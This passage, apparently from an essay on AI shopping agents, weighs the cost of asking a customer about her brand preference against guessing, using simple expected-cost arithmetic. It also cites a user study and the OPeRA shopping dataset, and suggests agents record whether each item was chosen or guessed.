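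The rule needs a figure for the cost of a mistake, which the log doesn't contain. The customer's even split between A and B could mean that she wants A on some days and B on others, or that she doesn't care. If she doesn't care, a mistake costs nothing and any question wastes her time. So the most useful question may be whether she minds which brand she gets. If the answer holds for the next ten orders, the agent can spread the 20p over all of them.

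Her answers may also be wrong. With q at 0.5, asking is still better than guessing if she answers correctly nine times in ten, because asking costs 20p and the remaining mistakes cost 10p, a total of 30p against 50p for guessing. If she is right only seven times in ten, the total is 50p, the same as for guessing. In *Beyond expert users*, 25 people answered questions about features of a sweater they might buy, and all of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After seeing examples, they could state a preference in 85 percent of cases. For someone who has hardly ever drunk B, a small packet to try may be better than a question.

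Some of these problems would shrink if shops and agents kept fuller records. *OPeRA* (2025) is a dataset of online shopping sessions that includes what was on the page, what the shopper did and the reason she gave at the time. An agent could similarly record, for each order it places, which brands were available, what they cost, and whether the customer chose the item or the agent guessed.
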